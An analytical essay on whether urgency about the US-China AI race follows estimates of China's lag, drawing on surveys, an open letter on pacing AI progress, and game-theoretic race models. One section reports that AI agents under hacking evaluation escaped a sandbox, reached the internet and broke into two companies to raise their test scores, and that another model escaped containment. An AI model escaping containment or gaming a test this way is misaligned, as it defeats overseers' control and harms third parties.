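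A week after the rule took effect, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months, citing the export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That lag is close to what CAISI had measured for DeepSeek V4, and it would not have surprised anyone in April. It sounded like a reversal in November only because so many people had spent the summer talking about a lag of weeks.

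| Date in 2026 | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| May | Amodei, dangerous cyber capabilities only | 6 to 12 months |
| July | Fedasiuk | Weeks |
| July | Interconnects | Perhaps 3 to 5 months |
| July | Liang | 6 to 18 months |
| 27 November | Ahmed, a forecast | Up to 9 months |

Much of the movement in this table comes from differences in what people were measuring. In December, a comparison by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, showed Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro leading all open-weight models on an index from Artificial Analysis. The rule on remote access had been in force for two weeks by then, far too short a time to affect a finished model.

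Estimates of China's lag fell from eight months to weeks, then returned to about nine months, all within seven months. That sequence is close to ideal for testing whether researchers' sense of urgency eases when the estimated lag grows again or stays high. But there is no matching series for researchers, and the closest one covers a different group and ends too early.

### A survey that closed a day early

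The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national security practitioners about AI in the spring and early summer. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 of the 350 people invited. Of the respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. They are not AI researchers, but they resemble the officials who would hire researchers or depend on their work.

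The survey opened the day before CAISI published its eight-month estimate for V4 and closed on 15 July, one day before K3. Nearly everyone therefore answered while the official view was that China was well behind. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 percent expected it to lower the risk, and 27 percent were uncertain. The question is about conflict, which a person may fear regardless of how far behind China is.

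Other answers bear more directly on urgency. Respondents' top concern about military AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond what commanders could control, followed by weapons that kill without human authorisation. The loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI came third. On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Only 2 percent strongly prioritised speed. That is low for a group whose work includes worrying about China, and it suggests that believing there is a competition does not automatically make people want to hurry.

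The sample may exaggerate this caution. The institute recruited through its own networks and had support for the project from the Future of Life Institute, which backs a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. People already worried about AI were probably more likely to answer.

The survey has not been repeated, and a second round would now be difficult to interpret. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili warns that the survey ended just before the incident at OpenAI. K3 and OpenAI's disclosure came five days apart, so a change in the answers could be due to either. The survey's separate questions could partly distinguish the two causes. K3 alone should raise concern about adversaries without changing beliefs about control. The incident should raise the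 estimated probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, for which the median answer was already 33 percent.

### Agents that broke out

OpenAI's disclosure concerned agents it had been testing for hacking ability. They escaped a locked environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Similar incidents at other companies came to light over the following weeks, including one in which K3 escaped containment, according to a WIRED article that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite. The danger evidently did not depend on which country had built the model.

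On 28 July, twelve days after K3's release, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to the list copied in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,324 when Willison described it a few days later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

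This is the best evidence so far of what staff at frontier laboratories were willing to say in public, though it covers a small minority of them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes Andrew Trask's comparison of the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The February column below gives signatures on the letter backing Anthropic's limits on military use.

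| Company | February letter, by 28 February | "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Share of staff, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not among the signing companies | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 93 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 573 | 199 | 1.9% |

Almost four times as many people at OpenAI signed the July letter as had signed the February one, while at Google only about a third as many did. Fear of the models can hardly have risen at one company and collapsed at the other, so the employers' attitudes are a likelier explanation. OpenAI endorsed the July letter and, by Altman's account, helped to shape its wording, whereas the February letter had challenged the Pentagon just as OpenAI was making a deal with it. The number of signatures therefore depends on what people feel free to say as well as on what they believe.

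### China as an obstacle, a partner and a reason for alarm

China came up at once in the argument over the letter. "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" asked the economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The risk of a pause depends on how far behind China is. If American laboratories were eight months ahead, they could stop for six and still lead when they resumed, provided China continued at its usual pace. Even a short pause would lose them first place if their lead were only a few weeks. Slowing down alone therefore looks reckless on Fedasiuk's estimate but manageable on Liang's.

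The signatories largely accepted Catalini's premise. They wrote that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing on its own, so they asked for international tools. Some experts envision something like nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and inspections, according to Fortune (2026). A small lag can even help the case for such a deal, since a country that is sure of winning has little reason to sign one. But an agreement would need China's consent and a way to catch cheating, and the tools the signatories asked for do not exist.

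Signatories brought up China for different reasons. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety. Jeff Klingner, also at Google, hoped that coordination would become possible once people in each country saw that people in the other wanted to slow down too. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, considered an arms race with China a much larger threat than rivalry among American laboratories. He compared the arms race to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists went ahead with a test despite having feared that it might ignite the atmosphere.

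Zhao's comment shows how badly a simple survey question could mismeasure threat-based motivation, which requires fear of the rival. If asked whether competition with China worried him, he would presumably say yes, very much. But he is afraid of what both countries might do to win, and that fear would not lead him to work harder for an American victory.

Some Chinese experts shared that fear, as WIRED reported in June 2026, a month before K3. Chinese company leaders discussed more practical concerns in public that year. Liang and Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, both spoke about computing power, and Zhang told the World Economic Forum that her company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". Neither remark is much evidence of how urgent the contest feels inside a Chinese laboratory. President Xi was due in Washington in late September, which gave officials some opportunity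 to compare fears. At the launch of the practitioner survey, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute urged the American side to use the talks before the visit to discuss AI's dangers in detail.

### Did worry move from China to the models?

Most researchers may not have worried much about China in the first place. Almost nobody mentioned geopolitics in University College London's 2024 survey. An OpenAI engineer who signed the letter in July 2026 might never have thought much about China, in which case signing would reflect a new fear rather than a decline in worry about China.

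Two signatories were thinking about China that month. Anika Somaia had drawn attention to the forecast that K3 made look wrong, and Dean Ball had publicly rejected the idea that distillation explained the model. Both were impressed by the Chinese advance and signed within two weeks. Ball wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. For these two at least, a smaller Chinese lag did not rule out preparing to slow down. Two people prove very little, but they are a counterexample to the claim that anyone who takes China seriously must want to speed up.

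The timing also suggests that K3 neither caused the letter nor did much to hold it back. On 4 June, six weeks before K3, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Many of the signatories' comments are about the speed of progress in their own laboratories. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock".

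Altman's position changed more visibly. At the Senate hearing of May 2025, he had opposed requiring companies to vet their models before release. In July 2026, with China apparently much closer, he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need to pace AI with the White House. If his urgency had tracked China's lag, K3 should have pushed him towards faster development. The break-in at Hugging Face is the obvious explanation for the change. A commercial motive is also possible, since cheap open-weight models were taking customers from OpenAI, and rules on frontier development could burden newcomers more than established firms. Joseph Krisciunas, an OpenAI employee who signed with reservations, stressed his opposition to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage.

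### Limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

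Such a limit needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, and 4 if that probability is one in four. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be an agreed minimum for laboratories.

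Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. R1 illustrates the last point, because the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 did not train the model to predict ordinary text any better. Although only R1 caused alarm, a limit on perplexity might well have treated the two models the same.

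The proposal also does not answer Catalini's question, because an agreement among American companies would not bind Moonshot. Compliance would be easy to check for Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download one and calculate its perplexity on a text of their choice. Outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for figures on those companies' private models. But this check is only possible after an open-weight model is released, and the model cannot be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it.

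## Why urgency might not follow the estimates

Hardly anyone who spoke publicly about the race seems to have relaxed when estimates of China's lag grew again in the autumn of 2026. They may have had good reasons to stay worried, they may have been worrying out of habit, or the rival they cared about may never have been China. Each explanation implies that something different would make them relax.

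### Stakes multiplied by chance

For anyone who fears losing the AI race to China, urgency is the size of the stakes multiplied by the probability that China gets the decisive technology first. China's estimated lag affects only that probability, and may not affect it much.

Suppose that China will reach the technology *g* months after the United States on average, but that the true difference could be larger, smaller or even negative. If it follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of σ months, then

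*P* = Φ(−*g*/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The table uses invented values of σ, one for a race that is hard to predict and one for a race that is nearly over.

| Average lag *g*, months | *P* if σ = 24 | *P* if σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 43% |
| 4 | 43% | 25% |
| 8 | 37% | 9% |
| 24 | 16% | Almost 0 |

In the unpredictable race, doubling the lag from four months to eight lowers China's chance from 43 to 37 percent. With stakes of 100, urgency falls by six points, which a survey with a five-point scale would probably not detect. If AI also came to seem about 17 percent more consequential over the same period, urgency would not fall. A researcher could therefore read every evaluation, revise *P* each time and still appear to ignore them. In the predictable race, the same increase in the lag cuts China's chance from 25 to 9 percent, so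 a researcher who stayed equally worried would need some other reason.

This defence of steady urgency therefore works best when the finish is far off or hard to foresee. It works less well for people who think the race is both decisive and nearly over. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, they reason that once AI can do AI research, any lead will grow by itself until nobody can catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Someone who believes this and expects the finish within a year or two should care very much whether China is four months behind or eight, so the urgency of the people most afraid of losing should follow the estimates most closely.

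Others question the stakes. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence. It adds that the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage was immediately decisive. On this view *S* is smaller, and a researcher could be calm even if the lag were only weeks.

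If people multiply stakes by chance, a two-year lag should calm them even though an eight-month lag does not. Researchers who agree about the lag should also feel more urgency the more they think is at stake. A survey could check this by asking about both the lag and the stakes.

### A reason to hurry at every lag

Members of the Trump administration have seen reasons for urgency in both a wide US lead and a narrow one. In clips played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially" and wanted to make sure America kept its lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose" the AI arms race.

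It can make sense to hurry because a narrow lead may vanish, or because a wide one needs protecting. But someone who accepts both arguments would hurry whatever the size of the lead, so they can't claim that a measurement of it was their reason. Officials who would have drawn the same conclusion from CAISI's estimate of eight months and from Ryan Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" were relying on something else. They may still be right to hurry, because the stakes might justify it at any plausible lag, but their urgency isn't evidence that they follow the estimates.

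The lag can still matter in Aschenbrenner's argument. He wanted America to have a healthy lead partly so that it could "cash in" some of that lead to do extra work on alignment (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would do this, since the current administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

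Researchers could be more specific than governments usually are. An interviewer could ask them how many months ahead America would have to be before they favoured slowing down, then see whether they keep to that answer when an estimate passes that number. If someone can't name a number, their urgency probably doesn't change with the estimates, at least about policy.

### What patent races imply

Economists have long modelled races in which the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the reward. In these models, a firm's effort depends on its position. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap between them shrinks.

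Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) shows why this happens in a race with two stages, such as research and development. Each firm chooses an effort *p*, which is its chance of a breakthrough per unit of time, and pays a cost *c*(*p*) that rises more steeply as *p* increases. It raises *p* until the cost of a little more effort equals the gain from a breakthrough, which is the value of the position it would reach minus the value of its present one. The paper's equations can be solved using an invented prize of 10, discount rate of 0.1 and cost of 1 + *p*².

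| Position of the firm | Effort *p* | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has finished the first stage | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| This firm has finished it, its rival has not | 2.22 | 5.56 |
| Its rival has finished it, this firm has not | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Both firms have finished it | 3.46 | 3.08 |

When the follower catches up, the value of the leader's position drops from 5.56 to 3.08. Winning the prize of 10 would then gain the leader 6.92 instead of 4.44, so its effort rises by more than half. The former follower works harder too, because the whole prize is now within reach. If American laboratories behaved like this and believed that Moonshot had caught up, Kimi K3 should have made them work much harder.

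The first two rows show that a firm that takes the lead works harder than it did when the firms were level at the start, even though its rival has slowed down. Being closer to the prize raises its effort more than the weaker competition lowers it. Grossman and Shapiro found the same result for most, but not all, of the values they tried in which the follower stayed in the race. In 2026 American laboratories were also advancing quickly while the estimates of China's lag moved up and down. If their staff believed they were nearer to AGI, that alone might have kept them from feeling calmer in November.

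A follower may also give up entirely. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that if the leader is sure to stay ahead, even a tiny head start makes the other firm drop out. The follower keeps competing only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, for instance by finishing an early stage first. In races where that is possible, firms compete hard while they are nearly even, and the others drop out once one is far enough ahead.

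This suggests that effort could change suddenly at some threshold. If a new training method could let a Chinese company leap ahead from eight months behind as well as from four, Americans would have little reason to relax when the lag grew from four months to eight. But their effort should drop sharply once a leap became impossible. If they instead multiplied the stakes by the chance of being overtaken, their effort would decline gradually as the lag grew. Distinguishing these two patterns would require a lag far longer than any recent estimate.

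Secrecy makes it even harder to relax. Fudenberg and colleagues found that when firms observe their rivals' progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, this chance disappears and the follower gives up. An American researcher who suspects that Chinese laboratories have unreleased models may therefore discount any published estimate of how far behind they are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities also make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

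In all these models, firms choose their spending and collect a prize. An engineer considering a government job would personally bear most of the burden and receive almost none of the benefit of a national victory. The models can better explain why a company pushes its staff harder than why someone would volunteer.

### When knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is that team's enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success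 as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level *s* depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Trying to win isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 lowers that chance to 40 percent.

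The race is safer when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and the actual gap between them can't affect their choice. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It averages 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities, because some races turn out to be close and the teams know it.

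The uninformed teams behave in a fixed way because they have no information to respond to. Researchers in the spring of 2026 had estimates to read, but these disagreed widely, and anyone who distrusted them all might sensibly have acted on an average. The model is about caution, though, and a researcher can work harder without becoming less careful. The model also suggests a danger in motivating people through fear of China. If a campaign to do so increased enmity, it would make the leader less safe unless its lead were large enough for complete safety.

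### Races in the laboratory

Experiments give these theories mixed support. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model on people and found that the gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment as predicted. Leaders invested no more than close followers, and followers did not give up as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found results closer to the theory. Players put in the most effort when tied, less when ahead and least when behind.

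In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a game about developing AI. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

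The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 later decisions by 338 players, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. When both had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step the player was ahead.

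That last result fits the tracking pattern, but it is fragile. It only just reached statistical significance, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. It also applied only to players who had been cautious. For someone who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the published coefficients imply that a bigger lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Players who began the game with an Unsafe choice also tended to choose Unsafe more often later. People already racing may therefore be slow to ease off when they get ahead, which would look like a ratchet.

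The players each competed with one other person for a modest reward over a few rounds. They knew exactly how far ahead they were, which no AI researcher does, and they hadn't spent years hearing that their opponent threatened their country.

### Persistent beliefs and familiar rivals

Beliefs can also outlast the evidence that produced them. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false scores. The experimenters later explained that they had decided the scores in advance. Even so, people who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people who had received low scores rated theirs.

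Similarly, a researcher who decided in January 2025 that China had caught up might still believe it after CAISI's evaluations, having since found other reasons for it, such as China's supply of engineers. If this explanation is right, the order in which researchers heard the news should matter. If two researchers both now put China's lag at eight months, the one who first heard of Chinese AI through R1 should be more worried than the one who first heard of it through CAISI. If they instead judged urgency by multiplying stakes by chance, they should be equally worried, as long as they agreed about the stakes and the uncertainty.

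The comparison with the experiment is loose, however, because the false scores contained no information, whereas R1 was a real and impressive model. Later tests showed only that people had exaggerated what R1 meant for China's position, so someone who stayed somewhat more worried than in 2024 was not necessarily holding on to a discredited belief.

Rivalry itself may raise effort. In *Driven to Win*, Kilduff (2014) found that members of an American running club ran about five seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race. He identified rivals as similar runners who had often met in close races. His data are observational, so runners may also have prepared better for races in which they expected to meet a rival. But if a history of close contests drives people, a new estimate of the present gap should have little immediate effect. OpenAI engineers also have far more of that history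 with Anthropic and Google than with DeepSeek.

### The rival across town

Competition among American companies could keep researchers hurrying whatever happened in China. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. Asked whether companies would release AI that can do AI research, one start-up founder said "the labs need to and want to win against each other". The founder added that they have to raise money every year and show investors that revenue is growing. In 12 interviews, people expected companies to keep such models to themselves to preserve their advantage over competitors.

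The technology itself was a source of urgency, regardless of how far behind China is. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Every participant at a frontier company said people there regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and a former frontier researcher said people inside the laboratories had seen first-hand how fast AI had progressed.

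Six interviewees worried that a company, a country or some other group would gain a lasting lead by automating research first. That worry comes closest to a fear of China, though it applies equally to an American company. The interviews were about automation and its governance, so it isn't surprising that China hardly came up. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the start-up founder was describing the large laboratories from outside.

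If American competitors are what drive researchers, a strong release from Anthropic should make people at OpenAI work longer hours than an equally strong one from Moonshot would. OpenAI could check this from its own records. If the records confirmed it, government recruiters would be discouraged, because wanting to beat Anthropic gives an engineer no reason to leave for a federal job.

Commercial interest explains company statements better than it explains how employees feel. Companies have long used the race narrative in lobbying, and they define victory in ways that suit their business. According to Transformer, Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic wants to deny China the chips that Nvidia sells. If commercial interest sustains these statements, they should change when a company's needs change, for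 instance when a bill comes up for a vote, rather than when CAISI publishes test results.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the race exists in the form Americans describe. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

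Their case rests on what China's government does. Most of its influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and its leaders have not made AGI a national target. They want companies and public services to use AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the main policy document, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan also told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming to achieve AGI (Chan, 2026).

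These sources are not fully independent, since the Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. He also accepts more of the opposing case than his conclusion suggests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He objects less to that idea than to the claim that China is pursuing such an advantage.

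The most direct reply is that Chinese institutions have announced such ambitions. CSET argues that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and is also promoting practical uses. It says China is funding several routes to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired AI, and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, have also spoken of pursuing AGI, though their companies have far fewer resources than their American competitors. Transformer reports that Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. This commits the state to working on general AI but not to winning, which puts the plan between CSET's position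 and Ó hÉigeartaigh's.

Another reply is that the Chinese government's intentions may matter less than Chinese companies' results. Those companies have stayed within about a year of the American frontier since the middle of 2024. If AGI comes from steadily improving the same kinds of model, a country could reach it soon after the United States without making it a goal. This is a good reason to track how far behind China is, but a weaker reason to fear domination, because a government that mainly wants better factories may not use AGI as Aschenbrenner expects.

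Both races could also be real. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes one race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, neither of which is meaningfully regulated. A researcher might then feel pressure from both and be unable to say how much came from each.

Finally, the belief that China is racing may help make it true. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously racing now but may feel compelled to if that belief takes hold. Transformer gives an example from July 2025, when Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference around the time the White House published its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. If American alarm leads Beijing to invest more, China's lag will shrink, which will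 seem to justify the alarm. So if a later survey found American researchers' urgency rising as the gap narrowed, that would not show that they were responding to China's progress, because American alarm might have helped cause it.
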